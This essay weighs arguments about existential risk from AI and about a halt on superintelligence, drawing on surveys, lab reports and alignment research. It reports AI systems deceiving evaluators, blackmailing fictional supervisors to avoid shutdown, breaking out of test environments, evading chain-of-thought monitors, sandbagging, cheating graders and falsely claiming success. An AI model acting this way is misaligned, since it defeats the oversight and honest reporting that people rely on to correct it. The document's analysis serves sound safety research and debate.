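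If we give every outcome equal probability, the chance of catastrophe depends on how we divide the outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes three permanent disasters: the end of human existence, the loss of an adequate civilisation, and the loss of meaningful human agency. Counting these alongside a single good outcome gives a 75% chance of catastrophe. Counting catastrophe as one outcome and dividing the good futures into nine kinds lowers the chance to 10%, without any new evidence about AI.

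Alexander makes a similar objection to one reading of Cowen. On that reading, if killing everyone is one of a hundred things the aliens might do, the chance appears to be 1%, and listing another hundred would halve it. Alexander replies that the scenarios aren't equally specific or equally likely. His 50% rule has the same weakness when he applies it to real events instead of nonsense words, because people always know something about real events. He doesn't rely on the rule for AI, where his estimate in 2023 was 33%. He also says that anyone who departs from 50% must present a specific case, but in that post he supports his 33% only by saying that he has thought about the question a lot.

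Assigning equal probabilities makes sense for a die because its faces are physically alike. The possible futures with superintelligence have no such symmetry, so giving them equal probabilities mostly reproduces the assumptions someone made when listing them.

### The record of past technologies

Forecasters often begin with a base rate, the frequency of an event in similar past cases. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a sceptical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the base rate of human extinction is zero and argues that estimates should start there. Taken literally, this fails because no evidence can raise a probability that starts at exactly zero. The record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people can only observe a history in which humans survived.

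Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to avoid assigning zero probability to a disaster that has not yet happened. After n trials without a disaster, it puts the chance of one on the next trial at 1/(n + 2). Alexander imagines an opponent who counts a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, none of which killed everyone. Laplace's rule, which Alexander does not use, would give about a 1% chance that the next one will. Alexander counters that a more intelligent human-like species has appeared about a dozen times and, he says, wiped out its predecessor each time. For twelve out of twelve, Laplace's rule would give 13/14, or about 93%.

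Alexander accepts neither list. Regulars on the forum LessWrong call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis", and he agrees with them that choosing the right comparison takes as much argument as estimating the risk any other way.

Critics of comparing AI to earlier inventions say that a printing press has no aims of its own, whereas a superintelligence could make plans, resist interference and help design its successor. This is a good reason to think the 1% figure is too low. The comparison with early humans is also flawed, because some of those species may have evolved into their successors rather than lost to them, and none designed its successor or could test it first. One reader of Astral Codex Ten also disputed that greater intelligence always brings control, arguing that chimpanzees are much smarter than mice but could not easily destroy them.

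AI's own record is another possible comparison, and perhaps a fairer one. According to an argument that readers of Astral Codex Ten discussed, safety campaigners worried about models trained with 10²³ calculations, then about models trained with ten times as many, and both proved safe. False alarms are a reason to place less trust in the people who raised them, but they have less bearing on superintelligence, because those models could not have taken control even if they had been inclined to. The record is also no longer spotless, because OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face.

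### Counting the goals an AI might have

Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that superintelligence built with current methods and current understanding "would go catastrophically wrong". One argument for this forecast starts from the number of goals an AI could have.

Only a tiny share of the goals a mind might pursue give much weight to human welfare. Training rewards good behaviour, but a great many goals would produce the same behaviour while a system is weak and people are watching it. Training is therefore unlikely to instil one of the few goals that are good for people. A superintelligence with almost any other goal would need energy, materials and freedom from interference, and it would take them at people's expense.

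Critics reply that this is the principle of indifference again, applied to goals instead of outcomes. There is no natural way to count goals, and training doesn't pick among them at random. Most of the mathematical rules that fit a set of training examples would produce nonsense on new ones, so someone who counted these rules the same way would expect neural networks never to work on new examples, yet they often do. Critics also doubt that an AI will have a single overriding goal, or that its goals must match human ones exactly for people to live well.

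The chance that an AI ends up with a good goal depends on how likely training makes each goal, as well as on how many of the possible goals are good. Suppose, for illustration, that a million goals fit the training and a thousand of them are good for people. If all are equally likely, the chance of a good one is 0.1%. If training makes each good goal a thousand times as likely as each bad one, the chance is about 50%.

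Defenders answer that training could just as easily favour bad goals, because it rewards whatever scores well, and deceiving the evaluators may score well. TVW mentions reports of models that violated instructions, tried to deceive evaluators or blackmailed fictional supervisors to avoid being shut down. These reports are evidence that current training does not reliably produce what developers intend, though they don't show how a much more capable system would behave. The counting argument does establish that good goals won't appear by luck, but it does little to settle whether engineers can produce them on purpose, because that depends on training.

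### How much evidence is a missing path?

The harder people have looked for a path to a good outcome, the more the lack of a demonstrated one (premise 3) should lower confidence that building AI can go well.

Suppose somebody starts with an even chance that a workable path exists. Let d be the chance that research so far would have demonstrated the path if there were one. There are then two ways to arrive at the present situation. Either a path exists and researchers have missed it, which has a probability of 0.5 × (1 − d), or no path exists, which has a probability of 0.5. The updated probability that a path exists is the share of the total that belongs to the missed path:

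(1 − d) / (2 − d)

This illustrative calculation comes from no published source. It assumes that researchers never think they have demonstrated a path when none exists. The table adds two other starting probabilities.

| Starting chance that a path exists | After the search, if d = 0.1 | If d = 0.5 | If d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

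Failing to find a path to a good outcome is only weak evidence that none exists if the search was poor. If the search was thorough enough to have an 80% chance of finding an existing path, its failure lowers the probability that one exists from 50% to about 17%. Someone who started at 90% would still think a path probably exists, so two people can agree about how thorough the search was and disagree about whether there is a path.

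There are reasons to put d fairly low. People at MIRI have worked on the problem for two decades, but for most of that time the systems they now worry about did not exist to study. Cowen argued in Marginal Revolution that people can't make AI safer until they have seen more AI progress. If he is right, no search could have succeeded yet. AI researchers also seem to think the search has been limited. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes a survey by the research group AI Impacts in which 72% wanted more or much more research on AI safety.

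If d is low, research so far would probably have missed a good path even if one existed, so the lack of a known path is only weak evidence of danger. But a low d helps the case for a pause, because further research may still find a path. A high d makes the danger look greater and leaves less reason to expect that more research will help, which fits a ban better than a pause. Supporters of a halt cannot claim both that experts have already searched thoroughly and that a few more years would probably solve the problem, unless they expect a new kind of research.

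The chance that a path exists also differs from the chance that things go well, because a company in a hurry might ignore the path or fail to recognise it. If there is a 47% chance that a path exists and a 60% chance that builders would follow it if it does, the chance of reaching a good outcome that way is about 28%. Any additional chance of a good outcome has to come from luck or improvisation.

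The same calculation also applies to the complaint that nobody has shown how a halt would go well. Few people have tried to design the institutions for a worldwide halt, and the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" were asking for that work to begin. The lack of a finished plan is therefore weak evidence that no halt could work, but it is a good reason not to assume that the first attempt would succeed.

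### Good outcomes without a plan

Many good things happened without anyone having planned them. Gutenberg did not plan the scientific revolution, which printing helped bring about, and the first people to control fire had not shown that it was safe. Premise 3 can therefore be true even if building superintelligence would turn out well, because people could find a path along the way.

The usual counter-reply is that earlier successes relied on trial and error. People burned down their houses, and sometimes whole cities, and then changed how they built. Enough people survived each mistake to correct it. If the first serious mistake with a superintelligence kills everyone, or leaves them unable to intervene, nobody can correct it. Trial and error can also be slow even when people survive, as with fossil fuels, another of Cowen's examples. People burned coal for well over a century before governments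 took its effect on the climate seriously, and governments have not yet corrected it.

Optimists can answer that trial and error still works if it happens on weaker systems. People discovered the Hugging Face intrusion and could study what went wrong, and several of the routes optimists defend depend on learning this way. The disagreement is about whether the lessons apply to stronger systems. If dangerous tendencies appear early and abilities grow gradually, developers can use what they learn from each generation of models to prepare for the next. But they will learn the wrong lessons if abilities jump, or if a system behaves well only until it can safely stop doing so.

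*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* complicates both positions. It points out that humanity may be able to recover from a severe catastrophe, so a first disaster need not be final. But people could also permanently lose control of their future without any sudden catastrophe. Trial and error depends on somebody noticing the error, and if people handed decisions to machines slowly, they might never agree at any point that something had gone wrong.

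### What researchers estimate

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its newest results in September 2026, from answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio, it emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. The general question was how likely future AI progress is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

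*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5% for existential risk from AI and a mean of 16.2%. The median later doubled, but the mean rose by only two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest change of opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the same question, but those models learned from text that people wrote, so their answers add little to what the experts said.

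People often misreport the question. Scher told TVW that the median researcher sees roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all", but the question also covers futures in which people survive but are disempowered. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he refused to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many questions assumed the doomers' point of view. If other sceptics also refused, the results exaggerate how worried the field is. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers reply that they randomly assigned people to differently worded questions in 2023, and that every version had a median of 5% or 10%. The result therefore doesn't depend on one wording, but nobody knows how the people who never replied would have answered. Portfolio notes that the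 survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less, so the results may instead understate the field's worry.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that how a question is framed can substantially change experts' answers. For example, respondents to the newest AI Impacts survey gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098.

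*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by Karanam, describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. Only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. This is compatible with a median estimate of 10%, since people can take a one-in-ten chance of disaster seriously and still worry more about something more likely. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would help spread false information, compared with 46% who were that concerned about powerful AI with badly set goals.

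Other surveys asked about different events, so their numbers don't measure the same risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the views of a standing panel. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected expert ratings over three rounds. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* covers a small poll by the news site Cybernews.

| Source | Who answered | What counted as a catastrophe | Answer |
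|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio, on AI Impacts | 1,580 AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panel, May–June 2026 | An AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damages before the end of 2050 | Median 62% |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 272 experts, late 2025 | For example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses, in 2025–2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
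| Alliancy, on Cybernews | 103 AI researchers, October 2026 | A catastrophe caused by AI this century | Over four in ten said at least 10% |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Self-selected audience at Harvard | Extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI development is "unimpeded" | Mean 50.5% before the event |

Estimates of AI risk often use the figure 10%, as a median or as a threshold, although the events they cover range from human extinction to a disaster that kills a million people. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Hinton told the BBC that 10% was not an unreasonable estimate, and also that "Nobody knows how to estimate it". People may often use the figure to mean that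 a danger is unlikely but serious. It is still informative that so many people who know the technology won't put the risk as low as one in a thousand.

Their estimates do not directly imply support for a halt. When AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

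AI Impacts also did not ask what would happen if companies built superintelligence without a demonstrated path to a good outcome. Some respondents may have assumed that someone would find a path first, or that superintelligence would never be built. Someone who puts the overall risk at 10%, and the chance that superintelligence is ever built at 50%, must put the risk at 20% if it is built, assuming all the risk comes from superintelligence. Researchers who answered in December 2024 could already see that nobody had demonstrated a safe path, and their estimates presumably reflect this. Raising their 10% because the path is missing would then count the same evidence twice.

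## The routes to a good outcome that optimists offer

Many opponents of a halt think developers already know roughly how to reach a good outcome. In their view, people who want a halt don't recognise the answer because they expect a proof instead of a lot of ordinary engineering. Some rely on training to produce well-behaved systems, some expect AI systems to work out how to align their successors, and some want companies to release each system gradually and correct whatever goes wrong. The large AI companies are trying all of these at once, so one approach may make up for a weakness in another. But to refute premise 3, optimists need evidence that some combination works from beginning to end.

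### Alignment by training

Parents can only reward, punish and set an example, yet most children grow up reasonably kind. Developers have finer tools, because they can read and change every number inside an AI system. The usual training method calculates whether raising or lowering each number slightly would improve the system's score, then makes all the changes and repeats the process many times. Optimists argue that training would tend to remove a secret plan, because the numbers that encode it are part of this calculation and the plan doesn't improve the score.

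On this view, developers reward good behaviour, training gives the system goals that produce such behaviour, and those goals last as the system becomes more capable. Some evidence supports the early part of this account. Language models originally just continued whatever text they received, and training on human ratings turned them into assistants that follow instructions and refuse many harmful requests. Optimists also argue that a user who tricks a model into giving dangerous advice has not shown that the model has harmful goals, since even a loyal employee can fall for a con artist.

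OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. OpenAI also found Astra better at keeping to what a user has permitted it to do.

The last step is the weakest, because a system that behaves well only while people can interfere would still score perfectly. Optimists answer that training favours simple solutions, and that a secret plan makes a system more complicated. That may be true of plans that bring no reward, but it does not cover deception that raises the score.

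OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the new model was more deceptive about which actions it had taken. It also pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI had full access to the model's internals and had just trained a better-behaved model, but the new one was still less aligned. Optimists can fairly reply that the company's tests caught the problem before release.

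Those tests depend on seeing what a model is doing. Current models write out much of their reasoning as text before they act, and companies use automated monitors to check this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI reported that monitoring works less well on Astra than on Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text.

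Weaker monitoring also makes good results harder to interpret. Suppose monitors used to catch 80% of serious misbehaviour and now catch 40%. The number of flags would halve even if behaviour had not improved. A fall in flags is therefore reassuring only if the monitors still work about as well as before.

Astra uses a "looped" design, which passes information through the same layers several times, so the model can do more of its work without writing anything down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

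If OpenAI's findings are right, developers got better at adjusting a single model's behaviour but worse at inspecting it. Training can make current systems behave better, but the argument that nothing can hide from training has become less convincing.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

If human researchers are too few or too slow, AI systems might do the alignment research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe a typical plan before criticising it. Developers build AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on their own, and confirm that the agents are not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). The agents then help to align the next generation and to gather evidence that it is safe. If it is safe, that generation does the same for the next, and people hand over more of the research each time. Proponents hope that each generation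 will be only slightly more capable than the last, so that the agents can handle the difference.

The best evidence for the early part of this plan is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley. It covered ten common failures, including deception, power seeking and agreeing with users who are wrong. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

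The score measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method had closed:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that went from 60% to 80% on a test would have closed half the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on any one test scored zero overall. They also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

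The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each one, the leading method also improved the model's result on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In longer, open-ended audits, the retrained models almost always did better than the originals.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research to propose methods for seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. This result is less decisive than it sounds, because the people could not test or revise their ideas, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the highest of that many noisy scores will be partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues do not regard it as a direct comparison. The difference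 in cost is more informative, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a human researcher $150. Agents that began from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

In most of the study, a powerful model worked on fixing much weaker ones, but the plan eventually requires a system to align a successor stronger than itself. Chen and colleagues tried this once, having Claude Sonnet 5 retrain an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable. After about 60 hours and with some 2,400 training examples, the retrained model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is a striking result for so little data, but the two models were only two points apart on a standard capability index (156 and 158), the early version had already had some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten failures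 Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

The study says little about failures that nobody knows how to measure, or about whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. Some failures may appear only when a system works for days, which would make experiments much slower. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. They also caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but some tried to hide a forbidden method from the automated reviewer. None of the cheating produced a reported result, although the agents did not try very hard to avoid detection.

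Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, think the plan could fail even if no agent schemes. Some research questions have no answer key, so people have to judge, for example, whether a result from a weak model applies to a strong one, and they are often wrong. If developers train agents to win human reviewers' approval, the mistakes that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Agents facing an alignment problem they could not solve would be in a similar position, and the most useful thing they could produce would be an honest report of failure.

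Combining many results is also difficult. Suppose ten tests each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. The chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million if the tests are independent, but still 30% if they all share one blind spot. Agents with the same training and the same weights are likely to share blind spots, so a large body of their research could make people far too confident.

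The two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues chose tasks with fixed tests partly because Bowkis and colleagues had explained why tasks without such tests are dangerous to automate. The agents can already do some useful research, but nobody has shown that people could safely leave the hard judgements to them. Supporters of a pause can also cite the August results, because if existing models can do alignment research this cheaply, people could use them for it without building more capable ones.

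### Gradual deployment with correction

Many optimists rely on trial and error with systems that are still weak enough to correct. Developers would make each new system only a little more capable than the last, give it limited access, look for failures, fix them and then extend its access. Some optimists add that the benefits of extra computing power diminish as systems grow, so sudden jumps in capability are unlikely.

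"AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known statement of a related view. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. They argue that AI will also spread slowly, because hospitals, banks and governments have to learn how to use it safely, and that even a very capable system has only the power that people and institutions let it have. They therefore recommend making society resilient and keeping people in control of how AI is used, rather than restricting its development.

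OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) gives an example of correction in practice. It reports that a few employees were using a model designed for long tasks when it began to misbehave in ways that earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests, improved the model's training and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring limited use. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, and says the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only ones of low severity.

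This is a success for the route, but a narrow one, because replaying old failures shows only that the developers can handle problems they have already seen. These problems also came to light only after earlier tests had missed them, which was acceptable only because the failures did limited harm.

Several of the incidents that followed did not depend on adoption. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems were still being tested. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes another OpenAI agent that reached a public chatbot during training. Anthropic has disclosed incidents from its own cybersecurity evaluations, and its *Alignment* page lists an October report on unintended actions that staff observed in tests and internal use. Slow adoption limits the harm from products, but it doesn't protect anyone from a system that gets out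 of the laboratory, because such a system can act on other people's computers before any hospital or bank adopts it.

It is less clear whether the incidents reveal bad goals. Anthropic told Congress that its own incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a statement it later walked back, according to a critic's list that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A badly configured test explains how an agent could reach real systems, but it doesn't fully explain why the agent went ahead. To be trusted with much greater power, a system would need to respect limits even when nobody enforces them. However, people noticed the incidents, stopped them and changed their practices, much as advocates of gradual correction would predict. OpenAI paused some of its training and later began training its frontier models without live internet access.

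OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that in the research phase the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". OpenAI instead relies heavily on isolating its models, and regularly has teams of its strongest models look for ways out. That seems sensible for present systems. But systems get harder to contain as they become more capable, so containment can give researchers more time to work on alignment but can't replace that work.

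Gradual correction also needs time between model generations. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz reports that METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. At 1.9 times the speed, a year's work takes a little over six months. Safety research may speed up too, but some failures appear only after long use, however fast the research goes.

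The weakest step is the assumption that people will still be able to correct any mistake. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a company could deploy a misaligned system before anyone noticed that its safety assessment was wrong. In every incident so far, people could still shut the systems down.

### How dangerous developers say their models are

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on testing and safety, with each major model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". The company said recent incidents had made it less certain. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at low. It also judged that Opus 5.5 could help with known chemical or biological weapons but not with novel ones, and that AI had not produced a sustained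 doubling in the pace of the company's development.

The card's other results were mixed. Opus 5.5 generally resisted malicious instructions hidden in web pages and documents at least as well as its predecessor. But in tests without the additional safeguards in Anthropic's products, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model evaluated. OpenAI's assessment of Astra was more alarming on one point, because Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. That level measures what a model could do, whereas Anthropic's misalignment rating estimates how likely disaster is, so readers cannot use them to rank the two models.

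Outside opinion has mostly agreed with Anthropic that the risk is "low". According to Mowshowitz, METR's review of the company's August assessment questioned the method but affirmed the low rating, and he tentatively agrees with that rating for the newer Mythos 5.2. But he disputes Anthropic's rating for AI research, because METR estimates a 1.9-fold speed-up, which is nearly a doubling.

These ratings are evidence against the claim that present models are already likely to cause a catastrophe. They are much weaker evidence about superintelligence, because they rest partly on what the models cannot do. The first claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. That is a good reason to worry less about a weak system, but it stops applying as systems improve. The report lists among its limitations that relevant abilities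 and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

### What would count as a demonstration

Carlsmith would require AI companies to produce safety cases. These structured arguments are a practical way to give critics evidence for each step of a path to a good outcome. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have long used them.

A safety case starts with a claim specific enough to be proved wrong, such as that a certain model will not cause a catastrophe while a company trains it. An argument then explains why the claim should be true, for example because the model cannot reach outside computers and monitors would stop the training if it tried. Each part of the argument needs evidence, such as the results of determined attempts to break out. People outside the company should then look for mistakes. *Safety cases for frontier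 AI* (2024) applied the idea to AI developers, who should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. Development here includes training, which matters because several of the 2026 incidents happened before release.

Anthropic's August report comes fairly close to this structure, with eight numbered claims and a list of limitations. One claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about is "very unlikely". Anthropic gives four reasons, including its experience with earlier models and its tests of current ones, and judges that each makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only to the extent that they are independent. All four draw on the company's own models, training and tests, so they could share blind spots.

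The review of that report was also limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work for METR relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The company had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions and they kept all their conclusions. The review is useful as outside criticism of Anthropic's argument, but it did not independently check the facts behind that argument.

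OpenAI proposed a similar requirement for training on 28 September, the day news broke that GPT-6.1 Astra would not come out. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a system learns from rewards. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but the company calls this an "aspirational north star". It admits that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complications.

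OpenAI's training guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would track whether models recognise that they are being tested, keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and pause a run automatically before it leads to harm. The newspaper notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to later use inside or outside the company. Yang (2026) explains in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that several senior managers would review each case and any of them could veto the run. A veto is valuable, but these reviewers all work for the company that wants to train the model.

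Mowshowitz welcomed the guidelines as a large improvement but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, partly because a list of known dangers leaves out the unknown ones. He also wanted companies to count attempted violations as incidents even when safeguards prevented them, which would give reviewers evidence about a system's tendencies before an attempt succeeded.

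OpenAI added some outside review in November, when it signed agreements with four research groups. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training rewarded subversion, whether strong tests can provoke it, whether models have attempted it inside the company, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Those are the right questions for the first route. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

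Another difficulty is that safety cases rely on tests. In a November post, quoted by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic wrote that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" and warned that small choices, such as the order of the answers in a multiple-choice test, can change the results.

By this standard, parts of each route have good support, but no route has it all the way through.

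| Route | Step | Does it meet the standard today? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers can read and change every number in a model | Yes |
| Training | Training reduces bad behaviour that tests can measure | Yes for small public models; less clearly for company models, which outsiders cannot fully check |
| Training | Good behaviour lasts when a system could take control | No |
| AI researchers | Agents find fixes for well-defined failures | Yes |
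| AI researchers | Agents align a successor much more capable than themselves | No; one early trial involved models of similar ability |
| AI researchers | People can tell when the agents' safety assessments are wrong | No |
| Gradual deployment | Developers notice failures and correct them | Partly; there are real examples, mostly known from the companies' own accounts |
| Gradual deployment | No failure along the way is beyond correction | Not for systems more capable than today's |

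The unsupported steps all concern either systems more capable than today's or judgements that no test can settle. Premise 3 therefore still holds, although lacking a demonstrated path is different from having no idea of one. A halt has no safety case either. To make one, its supporters would have to claim, for example, that certain governments could prevent large training runs for ten years without a war or a secret project, and offer evidence that critics could check.

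Optimists can object that no technology has ever had its whole path to a good outcome demonstrated in advance. Nobody could have written a safety case for a jumbo jet in 1903. Optimists would instead ask developers to justify one step at a time, with a new safety case for each. OpenAI's leaders have proposed a similar approach, with safeguards at each capability threshold. InfoCom reports that the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI would measure capability partly by how well a model predicts text, but outsiders cannot verify the figures it has published. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

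Going one step at a time makes the evidence easier to obtain, because each new system is only slightly beyond those already studied. But small risks accumulate. If each of ten successive generations has an independent 95% chance of being safe, the chance that all ten are safe is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 99% each, it is about 90%. Lessons from one generation could improve the odds for the next, but an unnoticed flaw could also persist through successive generations.

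## How much risk would make building worse than never building

Whether a combined risk of about 40% over ten generations of AI is too high depends partly on what people would lose by refusing it. A risk threshold is the probability of catastrophe above which never building AI is better than building it now. Governments can also wait, and having that option can only make building now less attractive, so the threshold is an upper limit on the risk worth taking today.

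The level of risk at which building AI becomes worse than never building it depends heavily on whose interests count. The person-affecting view includes only effects on people who exist now, while the impersonal view also includes effects on everyone who might live later.

### Bostrom's calculation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make the dangers of AI a serious subject, so his latest paper surprised many of his readers. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes the person-affecting view and begins by comparing launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it.

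People alive today have about 40 years left on average, because global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom assumes that a safe superintelligence would develop medicine good enough to give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007 ≈ 1,400). If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

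(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The general version is

x < 1 − (q₀ m₁) / (q₁ m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly chance of death without superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ is the yearly chance after a successful launch (1/1,400). The quality of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. A constant yearly risk of m gives an average of 1/m more years, so q/m is life expectancy adjusted for quality, and the formula compares the two futures on that measure. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong gives these thresholds:

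| Average years left after a successful launch | Life equally good | Life twice as good | Life ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

In the lower row, superintelligence fails to stop ageing and adds only 20 years of life. Even then, a one-in-three risk of immediate death would leave life expectancy no lower than it is now.

### Surgery or Russian roulette?

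Hunt and Yampolskiy titled their Nautilus article "Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette". Bostrom rejects the comparison because someone who declines to play Russian roulette goes home unharmed, whereas people who decline to build superintelligence still die. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody does. He compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who expects to live several more months. Bypass surgery might kill the patient on the operating table, but it might also bring many healthy years.

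He is right that refusing the operation isn't safe. But a surgeon can tell the patient how earlier operations went, and nobody has launched a superintelligence before. The patient also has only months to live, while the average person has 40 years. For a healthy 30-year-old, an immediate launch is more like a dangerous operation to prevent an illness that is decades away. Other people also survive when a patient dies in surgery, but they might not survive a failed launch.

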